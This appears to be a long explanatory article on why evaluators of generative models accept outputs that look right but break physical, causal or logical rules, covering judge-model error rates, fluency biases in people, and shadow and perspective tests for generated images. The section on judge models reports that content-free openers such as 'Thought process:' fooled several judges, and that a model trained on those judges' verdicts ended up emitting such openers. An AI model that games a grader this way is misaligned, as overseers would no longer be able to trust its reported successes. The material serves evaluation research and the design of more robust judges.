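# How plausible surfaces hide structural errors from evaluators of generative models

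## What does it mean for an output to look right and be wrong?

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, videos, computer programs or written arguments on request. Before anyone relies on an output, a person or other software usually judges whether it is good enough, often by how it looks or reads.

In each of these four invented examples, the output looks right but contains an error. A photograph shows two fence posts on flat ground in the afternoon sun, with one shadow falling towards the camera and the other away from it. In a video, water pours from a jug into a glass until the jug is empty, but the glass never fills. A program meant to return the median of a list passes all its tests, which use only lists with an odd number of entries, but usually fails when the number is even. A proof meant to show that a whole number is even whenever its square is even instead shows the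 converse, that even numbers have even squares.

Surface plausibility is how correct an output seems before anyone checks it, judging by features such as realism, fluency, formatting and confidence. A structural error occurs when the output breaks a physical, causal or logical rule that it must obey to be correct. Those rules depend on what the output is for. A cat hanging in mid-air is acceptable in a cartoon but is an error in a simulated scene used to train a robot.

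Physical rules concern what light, matter and moving bodies can do, and the fence posts break them. Causal rules concern which events bring about which others, and in what order. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physical errors in generated video, describes a clip that breaks both. A block of ice sprays water with no visible cause, which is a causal error, and then grows as it melts, which is a physical one. Whether footage obeys these rules is a separate question from whether it is genuine. A real recording of melting ice breaks them if somebody plays it backwards, and a wholly synthetic clip may obey them.

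Logical rules govern whether one statement follows from another. They apply to programs because a specification covers every permitted input, so a program that fails on even one of those inputs is incorrect. Similarly, a proof with an invalid step is invalid even if its conclusion is true. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used this principle to build 1,001 flawed maths solutions. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the derivation with a circular one, and kept the original answer every time.

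### Evaluators and what they see

An evaluator is a person or system that decides whether an output is good. Lay raters see roughly what an audience sees. Zhang and colleagues asked 16 untrained viewers to watch short clips and call each one realistic unless they noticed a clear glitch. Experts know more and usually have better working conditions. The 90 annotators in the same project had science or engineering degrees, slow-motion playback and a list of failure types, and they marked the timing of each fault to a tenth of a second. Differences between lay and expert judgement are therefore often partly due to differences in tools and time.

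A metric is a formula that turns an output into a number. Common video metrics measure how closely generated clips resemble real ones in their overall statistics, or how well the frames match the prompt. The glass that never fills could score well on both. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Neat layout and confident comments don't affect the result, but the suite can't catch errors that occur only on inputs nobody wrote a test for. A judge model is a language or vision-language model that scores or accepts the outputs of other models. It receives the text, or for video often a sample of frames, and returns a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. It can in principle check every step of a proof, but it may not do so.

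### Where reference verdicts come from

To say that an evaluator erred, a researcher must compare the evaluator's verdict with a more reliable one. This reference verdict is the best available decision on whether an output is correct. Researchers get it from an answer key, a test suite, a panel of experts or a program that checks proofs. They can also plant a known flaw, called a seeded error, in a sound output, so that they already know the altered output is wrong.

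Reference verdicts can be badly wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The question or the reference solution was defective in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 19. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where the graders had marked every attempt wrong, so the audit provides little evidence about wrong answers that the graders accepted.

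Programming benchmarks can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming problems, are broken. Some tests reject correct code because they require details that the task never mentioned, while others check too little and pass incomplete fixes. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined problems that models often failed in an older benchmark and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working code.

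Panels help, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues had two experts annotate each video and a senior expert settle disagreements, and they still expect some noise in the labels. A panel of judge models is a much weaker reference than its size suggests, because the members tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated checking, estimates that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), at least six of eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of 11,015 cases from a maths benchmark, so a majority vote would have marked all of those answers correct.

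### Three numbers and a worked example

The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct. On its own it can mislead, since an evaluator that rejects everything has a perfect rate of zero. Discrimination, written J, corrects for this by subtracting the acceptance rate on flawed outputs from the acceptance rate on sound ones. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell sound outputs from flawed ones. The statistic comes from medical testing, where it is named after W. J. Youden, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it to choose judge models. People who use the outputs usually also want to know the precision, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

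Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are valid, and a judge accepts 95% of the valid proofs and 25% of the invalid ones. (These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real proof graders.) J seems respectable at 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, but the judge accepts 190 valid proofs and 200 invalid ones, so only 49% of the accepted proofs are valid. This happens because the model wrote four times as many invalid proofs as valid ones.

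If p is the share of proofs that are valid, a the acceptance rate for valid proofs, and f the false acceptance rate, then the share of accepted proofs that are valid is pa / (pa + (1 − p)f). The table holds a at 95% and varies f and p.

| Case | Valid proofs in 1,000 | False acceptance rate | J | Accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 25% | 0.70 | 390 | 49% |
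| False acceptance doubles | 200 | 50% | 0.45 | 590 | 32% |
| Better generator, same judge | 500 | 25% | 0.70 | 600 | 79% |
| Better generator, subtler errors | 500 | 83% | 0.12 | 890 | 53% |

The third row shows the effect of improving only the generator. The judge and its J are unchanged, but accepted proofs, which were correct about half the time, are now fairly trustworthy. J and precision measure different things, so a reader can't work out one from a report that gives only the other.

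The same arithmetic applies in practice when a checker has to flag rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are fake, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent tool are right. Varying the share of fakes between 1% and 5% changed that figure but barely changed the tools' ranking.

Accuracy is a worse measure than either number. The judge at the starting point classifies 790 of the 1,000 proofs correctly, but a judge that rejected every proof without reading it would get 800 right, despite having a J of zero.

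Collot and colleagues show that J is also useful for comparing generators, because the difference between two models' acceptance rates equals the true difference multiplied by J. In the table, 50% of the better generator's proofs are valid, against 20% of the other's, a difference of 30 points. The judge accepts 60% and 39%, a difference of 21 points, which is 30 multiplied by the judge's J, 0.70.

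But models with similar values of J can tend towards opposite errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepted 2.0% of wrong ones and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Their J values are about 0.50 and 0.59. If they checked the 1,000 proofs with the same error rates, 38% of the proofs the language model accepted would be valid, compared with 88% for the reward model.

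That comparison makes the reward model look better than it is, perhaps much better, because the wrong answers were synthetic corruptions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of checkers, argues that a false acceptance rate is meaningful only when measured on the generator's own errors. A checker may be excellent at catching random mistakes but poor at catching those a particular model tends to make.

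Good evidence supports this worry and weakens the case for the optimistic third row of the table. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from a small model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves on the page, while strong ones carry an early mistake through consistently and produce a well-organised wrong solution. The fourth row uses the 83% false acceptance rate. Half of all the proofs are valid, compared with 53% of those the judge accepts, so judging adds three percentage points. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls this difference the verifier gain; at the starting point it was 29 points.

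The rates also change with the difficulty of the task and, for human judges, with the frequency of errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using separate rates for each programming task instead of one pooled rate halved the forecast error. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1% and detection fell from about 93% to 70%, so false acceptance rose from about 7% to 30%. Clinicians also missed more when researchers slipped the same cases into their ordinary workload, where disease is rare. The formula for J does not depend on how common errors are, but a tired evaluator who has seen no errors for an hour can have different rates from those the researchers measured.

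### Three ways to miss an error

A false acceptance rate measures how often an evaluator accepts wrong outputs, but not why. The evaluator may have lacked the evidence to detect the error, had the evidence but not checked it, or detected the error but not counted it against the output. People often fail to distinguish these causes, although more evidence helps only in the first case.

Radiologists have long made a similar distinction, between abnormalities they fail to notice and ones they notice but misjudge. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked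 at it for longer but still did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* uses a rougher test, whether the abnormality was visible in retrospect, and attributes 60–80% of errors to failing to notice the abnormality and 20–40% to misjudging it. Misjudgement has a somewhat larger share in the eye-tracking study, perhaps because the study counts a long gaze as noticing, and a radiologist can look at a nodule for a long time without noticing it.

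The evaluator could not see the error in the median program because no test used a list of even length. A video judge could similarly miss an error that falls between sampled frames, but missing frames were not the main problem when Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on third-person clips. Its J fell from 13.7 percentage points at one frame per second to 10.5 at five and 8.1 at ten. The researchers suggest that the part of such models that encodes images may lose brief visual cues, in which case an error can be present in the input but never reach the model's reasoning.

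Failure to check an output is easiest to document where checks are recorded. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied code changes written by AI agents in public projects. For 40.1% of these changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, which is about the rate for human-written code. The researchers warn that such trends can reverse under other reasonable analytical choices, such as whether to count the developer who assigned the task as an independent reviewer.

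*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted one intermediate number in each maths solution but left the final answer right. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the corrupted solutions, the same as for the untouched ones, even though they had the full text. When the experiment corrupted the final answer instead, two of the three rejected most solutions. Those two were more lenient when the wrong value ran consistently through the whole solution, although this made more of the mathematics wrong. They seem to have mostly checked the answer and whether the text agreed with it.

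A verdict alone doesn't show whether such a judge missed the bad step or excused it, so Sun and colleagues classified the judges' written reasoning. They use "blind endorsement" for missing a flaw completely and "forced rationalization" for noticing something odd and inventing a justification. The classification is imperfect because another model did the sorting, agreeing with human annotators in 74% of a sample of 100, and because only summaries of the reasoning were available for some judges. In one example, the problem was to find how many toy trucks a boy owns if he has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in all. The solution asserted the answer, 20, citing made-up laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The judge, GPT 6 Astra, wrote that these principles justified nothing, but it credited the solution with an equation that wasn't there and gave full marks.

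The judge's instructions were to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning, but it identified the fault and treated it as unimportant. One could defend the grade by a looser standard, because the solution states that 20, once doubled for the cars, completes the 60. This confirms the answer without deriving it, and many teachers would accept that.

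## Why do people and judge models reward fluent outputs?

A statement is easier to take in when the print is clear, the wording is simple, or the reader has seen it before. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". The usual theory is that people who don't know whether a statement is true treat the feeling of ease as a sign that it is.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the theory with coloured text. They showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background and asked whether each was true. The students said "true" more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out clearly, than when it was green, yellow or light blue, although colour was unrelated to the statements' accuracy. Later researchers put the effect at about 0.13 standard deviations, which is small.

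The effect of perceptual fluency on truth judgments may be smaller still. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with published ones, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

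The evidence on repetition is much stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they found that repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. Fluency may not fully explain this. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, describe a rival theory in which a repeated statement seems truer because the reader's memory already links the things it mentions.

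Both kinds of experiment mostly concern people who are unsure. Calio and colleagues chose trivia that people in a pretest could not settle, such as whether Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon, because repetition can hardly increase belief in a statement that everyone already believes. They also tested the same people twice, about a week apart, and found that how much repetition affected a person in one session barely predicted how much it affected them in the next, probably because the measure was unreliable. An employer therefore could not use it to screen out susceptible raters.

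### Equations and brain scans

Proofs and programs contain technical material that some evaluators can't follow. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested how such material affects a reader's opinion. He recruited 200 American adults with a master's degree or doctorate through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read two abstracts from published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of people with a criminal record, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. He had adapted the sentence and its equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the symbols matched nothing in either abstract.

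The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the effect depended on the reader's field. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Points gained from the equation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
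| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but 16 people are too few to establish that. There is a reasonable case for immunity only in maths, science and technology, where the range excludes an effect as large as the humanities average. Experience of reading research gave no protection, as people who had read more than 100 reports showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson did not test mathematical skill directly, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible.

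The nonsense math effect is plausible, but it rests on one online experiment, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) made the related claim that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive, but Dragicevic and Jansen could not reproduce the finding in 2018.

There is better evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008). Participants rated explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation of this finding was that people project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated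 the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half the explanations also included irrelevant mentions of brain scans and the frontal lobe.

Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised the novices' and students' ratings but not the experts', and the experts rated good explanations lower when they included it.

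*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that one exact replication and two with new materials confirmed the result. Väth and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild but clear effect among lay people. In their own preregistered study of 430 people, neuroscience again made explanations more convincing mainly to less expert readers. In their classroom exercise, by contrast, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of a single finding over the years, and adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

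In the preregistered study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap widened with expertise. Some people with years in academia gave the empty restatements two or three points, so experts could ignore the decoration and still fail to notice that the reason was missing.

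Expertise doesn't protect people from padding either. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* describes a randomised trial in which 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (the people who weigh up the reviews) at a research conference scored reviews of papers. The mean score was 3.73 for short reviews and 4.29 for versions that the researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. Length alone doesn't explain the appeal of neuroscience, though, because several of the studies that Väth and colleagues cite controlled for length.

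### The price of checking

Readers get an impression of fluency just by reading, but finding out whether a step follows takes time and often training. Suppose an evaluator gives a wrong verdict with probability s after a quick read and t after a proper check. If L is the evaluator's loss from a wrong verdict and c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units, then checking is worthwhile only when (s − t)L > c.

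Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 20%, t is 5%, and the check takes time worth $5. The evaluator should check only if a wrong verdict would cost them more than about $33. If only one wrong verdict in twenty is discovered, the penalty for a discovered one must exceed about $670 to justify the check. Few rating jobs carry such a penalty. A hurried rater who relies on the surface may therefore be acting rationally, even if the errors cost the eventual users far more than $670.

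Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on expertise. Somebody who cannot follow a proof will judge it no better after an hour, so t equals s and no penalty, however large, makes checking worthwhile. Eriksson paid all his participants $0.50 for about five minutes' work, so the scientists had no more reason than anyone else to make an effort, but they could perhaps see at a glance that the equation was out of place.

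Judge models face a similar constraint. A judge that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately has no room to work through a derivation. Letting it write out its reasoning first makes this possible but takes more computation per verdict, and the extra computation doesn't always go into checking.

### Ratings of text from language models

The early evidence on AI-written text concerns how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark errors and give an overall preference. Assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and they preferred the more assertive outputs. Their overall scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) raised a similar concern about the judge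 models that researchers use to benchmark alignment.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case of responses that contain no answer. They found the problem while training a model whose outputs had shrunk to openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. They then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and phrases such as "Thought process:". Each judge saw the question and the reference answer, and had to say whether the response matched. None of the responses contained an answer, so the share accepted is a false acceptance rate.

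The table shows these rates alongside the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of how well judges check answers against a reference. The average covers all ten responses on five question sets, and the last column gives the worst combination of response and question set. Master-RM-7B is a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist the trick.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
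|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges differ little in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty ones.

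Judge models sometimes accept answers with no content, but this may not be a bias towards fluency. A colon isn't fluent, and no human rater would find it persuasive. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time, which suggests that sounding like a solution helps. But on harder maths problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time and that sentence 44.5% of the time.

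Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate on the grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question works out its own answer, finds that it matches the reference and says "yes" without properly checking the response. Omitting the question helped less on general reasoning, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and some of those responses can't be graded without seeing the question.

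Zhao and colleagues also had the judges reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut false acceptance from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from mixed subjects but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school maths. For Qwen2.5-7B, the overall false acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models did not consistently have lower rates either. Within the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined low false acceptance with good agreement on ordinary answers, but false acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

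Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness simply by adding 20,000 first sentences from model-written solutions, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data. The judge's false acceptance rate fell almost to zero, even though none of the ten test responses was in that data. This is good evidence that developers can train out a known weakness of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that they can train a judge to catch one bad step in a complete, confident solution, because the added examples taught the judge to reject answers that had not yet begun.

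These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well reject every empty response. But newer judges can still be too lenient with a response that has some content, as GPT 6 Astra was with the toy-truck solution.

### When fluency is good evidence

An obvious objection is that fluent work is often better. A student who understands a proof usually writes it more clearly than one who doesn't. A referee of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues made the general point in the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026), calling fluency "a valid correlate of all major truth criteria", including coherence and agreement with what the reader already knows. On this view, people go wrong when they misjudge why a text was easy to read, for instance by crediting a coherent argument when the cause was a legible font.

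The value of fluency as evidence of correctness seems to depend on who or what produced the text. If 80% of a class's correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones read smoothly, and half of all the solutions are correct, then 73% of the smooth ones are correct. A teacher with no time to check does fairly well by trusting them. But if a language model writes smoothly in 98% of its correct solutions and 95% of its wrong ones, and half are again correct, then only 51% of its smooth solutions are correct. Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that are smooth minus the share of wrong ones that are, is 0.50 for the class and 0.03 for the model. A teacher who trusts smooth writing from the model as much as from the class will therefore trust the model's work far too much.

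A smooth solution is evidence that the students understand the problem, because they would find it hard to write one otherwise, but the model can write one whether or not it understands the problem. The comparison of checkers by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this, since the stronger generators' wrong solutions were better organised and harder to catch. Confidence is probably just as easy for a model to produce, because it can state a guess as firmly as a fact. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive.

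The correlation also fails when someone adds the surface feature separately from the content, as Eriksson did with his equation. It may be weakest where evaluators most need it. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, but that doesn't help them judge a claim they can't already assess.

Clumsiness can still help an evaluator spot errors after fluency has stopped being a useful sign of correctness. In the invented example, only 29% of the model's clumsy solutions are correct, so an evaluator would be right to suspect them. But they make up just 3.5% of its output, and most of its wrong solutions are smooth.

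## What errors hide in realistic images and diagrams?

Realistic textures and lighting can hide bad geometry in a generated image. A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image by fixed rules, so certain lines in a real photograph must meet at certain points. Image generators learn what photographs look like, usually without calculating where those lines should meet. Anyone can check whether they do by extending them with a ruler.

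### Two tests with a ruler

Parallel edges that recede from the camera appear to converge on a vanishing point, as railway tracks do. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, starts from the rule that a point X across, Y up and Z in front of the camera lands on the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. If a straight edge runs from that point in the direction (a, b, c), the point t steps along it lands at (f(X + at)/(Z + ct), f(Y + bt)/(Z + ct)). As t grows, this image point approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which doesn't depend on where the edge starts, so all edges with the same direction converge there. Edges that don't recede (c = 0) stay parallel in the image.

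An evaluator can test a picture of a kitchen by extending the lines between the floor tiles until they meet, then extending the edges of a countertop that runs parallel to them. Both sets should meet at the same point. If the counter stands at an angle to the tiles, its edges should meet elsewhere on the horizon line that the tiles define, because the countertop and the floor are both level.

A similar rule applies to shadows. Light travels in straight lines, so a lamp, a point on an object and that point's shadow lie on one line, both in the scene and in the picture. Suppose a picture shows three objects with shadows and a street lamp at (0, 0), with x increasing to the right and y increasing downwards. The table gives directions in degrees below the horizontal.

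| Object point | Its shadow | Direction from object to shadow | Direction from lamp to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post (2, 3) | (4, 6) | 56° | 56° |
| Box (5, 2) | (10, 4) | 22° | 22° |
| Bin (3, 5) | (7, 9) | 45° | 59° |

The lines for the post and the box pass through the lamp. The bin's line passes two units below it, so the lamp cannot have cast that shadow. The shadow still doesn't look odd because it falls down and to the right like the others, at an angle between theirs.

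If the lamp is outside the frame, the test needs at least three lines, because any two that aren't parallel meet somewhere. Farid's method finds the point with the smallest sum of squared distances from all the lines. For the post, the box and the bin, that point is about (−0.7, 0.0), which lies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 units from their lines. These distances are too large, for shadows four to six units long, to be explained by careless drawing or lens distortion, so at least one shadow is wrong. Adding a fourth, correct shadow would show that the bin's shadow is the wrong one, because the other three lines would meet at one point.

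The test assumes a single main light, which can be the sun or a lamp. It also works when the light is behind the camera, but the lines then meet in the lower half of the image plane, beyond the shadows. A flat mirror allows a similar check. Lines joining objects to their reflections are parallel in the scene, so they must share a vanishing point in the picture.

### From DALL·E 2 to the 2026 generators

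Farid applied these tests to pictures from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022. In each of 25 kitchens, the floor tiles were accurate to within a few pixels, but the countertop had the wrong vanishing point. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, most of the shadows seemed reasonable at first glance, but the shadows in each picture were inconsistent with a single light source.

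Farid called DALL·E 2's pictures locally consistent but globally inconsistent. A floor or a cube with its shadow can be right by itself, and the error appears only when someone compares separate parts of the picture. Errors in mirror reflections were more obvious. When Farid asked for a toy dinosaur and its reflection, the reflection plainly didn't belong to the scene in 22 of 25 attempts.

*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether geometry alone could distinguish generated images from real ones. The researchers trained a conventional detector on pixels and kept the real and generated images that it misclassified or classified with low confidence. They also trained three classifiers without pixel input. One received the outlines of objects and shadows, another the straight lines in the image, and the third a map of the apparent perspective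 at each point. On the images that were difficult for the pixel detector, these classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

These results show that generated images differed from real ones as a group, but not that each one contained an error. For example, images from a generator that favoured head-on views might be distinguishable from real ones even if none contained an error. Farid's line-drawing is better evidence of error, but he tried it on only a few kinds of scene.

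Both studies are now dated, and nobody seems to have published the same ruler tests on the leading generators of 2026. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a method for correcting perspective in generated pictures, reports that models such as Stable Diffusion still often get vanishing points wrong, especially in buildings. But Stable Diffusion is an old family of models, so this is limited evidence about the best ones.

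Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on shadows. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, they removed an object's shadow from each of 458 real photographs and had image generators draw a new one, without telling them which way it should fall. A vision-language model then reported whether the new shadow pointed left, right or down the picture. By this measure, OmniGen2 got 61% right, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 73%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also known as Nano Banana Pro) 79% and FLUX.1 Kontext 80%, compared with 33% for guessing.

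The model that read the shadows also made mistakes. Human annotators found that FLUX.1 Kontext got the shadow direction right in 86% of scenes, so these generators clearly take some account of the light. But the test was lenient, since a shadow can point broadly left and still fail the line test, and most of each picture was a real photograph with correct lighting. A generator that draws the whole scene has more chances to introduce inconsistencies.

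### What people notice

Studies seem to disagree about whether people notice lighting errors. Early experiments found that people could quickly pick out a cube lit from a different direction to its neighbours, but Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2005) found only limited sensitivity to inconsistent lighting in more complex scenes. Farid and Bravo (2010) showed people computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Almost everyone noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but people performed close to chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room.

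People did no better with real photographs. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested 707 people on ten photographs each, half of them altered. Overall, participants scored close to chance. They were better at noticing added or missing objects than impossible shadows or geometry, although the researchers had expected physically impossible edits, such as a shadow on the wrong side of a face, to be easier to find than plausible ones.

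People in that experiment had to judge only whether someone had altered the photograph, so they may not have thought to check the shadows. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) asked about shadows directly in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* They showed 102 participants rendered city scenes, marked one lamppost in each, and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the others. In the flawed scenes, they replaced that shadow with one from a light 800 metres further to the left or right. Participants had unlimited time and knew that there was only one light. Participants accepted 75% of the correct shadows and 54% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.21.

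Three master's students did far better in a study by Morita and colleagues. They judged photographs in which the researchers had mirrored an object and its shadow but not the background. The students scored 92.6% (a J of 0.85) when they saw one image at a time and 90.9% when they chose between the correct and mirrored versions.

| Study | Scene | Size of the error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
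| Farid and Bravo | Rendered simple shapes | Shadows in opposite directions | Nearly 100% |
| Farid and Bravo | Rendered simple shapes | Two lights on the same side | Close to 50% |
| Nightingale and colleagues (2019) | Rendered city, one marked lamppost | Light moved 800 m sideways | 61% |
| Morita and colleagues | Real photograph, one marked object | Shadow turned by a median of 153° | 92.6% |

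The size of the error probably explains most of the gap. The choice between two images can't explain it, because the students did just as well with a single image. Mirroring turned the shadow by more than 90° in 85% of the photographs, so these errors resemble the blatant ones that Farid and Bravo's participants found easy. Across their seven experiments, Nightingale and colleagues also found that people did better with larger manipulations. On this evidence, most people would miss the bin's shadow, which is only 14° off.

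Other differences may have helped the students. Mirroring the object also moved the shading on its surface, which gave them a second clue. The three students were in a research project, while the lamppost judges were unpaid volunteers online. Nobody has given the same people both sets of pictures, so it's hard to say how much each difference matters.

People can also use shadows well as evidence when they have a reason to check them. In 2016, a couple claimed to have climbed Everest and produced summit photographs stamped 6.25 a.m. Other mountaineers accused them of forgery, and the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. Nepal banned the couple from its mountains for ten years.

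Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark the places in 52 AI-generated pictures that revealed how they were made. When participants marked a person, they mostly chose the face or hands. A distorted hand is thus more likely to attract ordinary viewers' attention than a countertop with the wrong vanishing point, even though the countertop may matter more to someone building a 3D model of the room.

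Generators may also share some of people's tolerance for such errors. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) asked 105 people to rate how natural rendered scenes looked before and after an object's shadows, reflections or shading were mirrored. The drop in ratings varied with the object's shape, and people noticed even small mismatches in a reflection's colour. Fukiage then measured how much the same changes increased the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators, a rough guide to how improbable each altered scene is under the model. For the best model, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.64.

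If this carries over to what the models generate, training on photographs will tend to remove the errors people notice first and leave more of those they tolerate. That is speculative, because Fukiage measured responses to altered scenes, not the mistakes generators make.

### What judge models notice

Morita and colleagues gave their photographs to 19 open vision-language models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were often good at describing a shadow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell left from right 92% of the time. But when asked whether a shadow was consistent with the scene, every model scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

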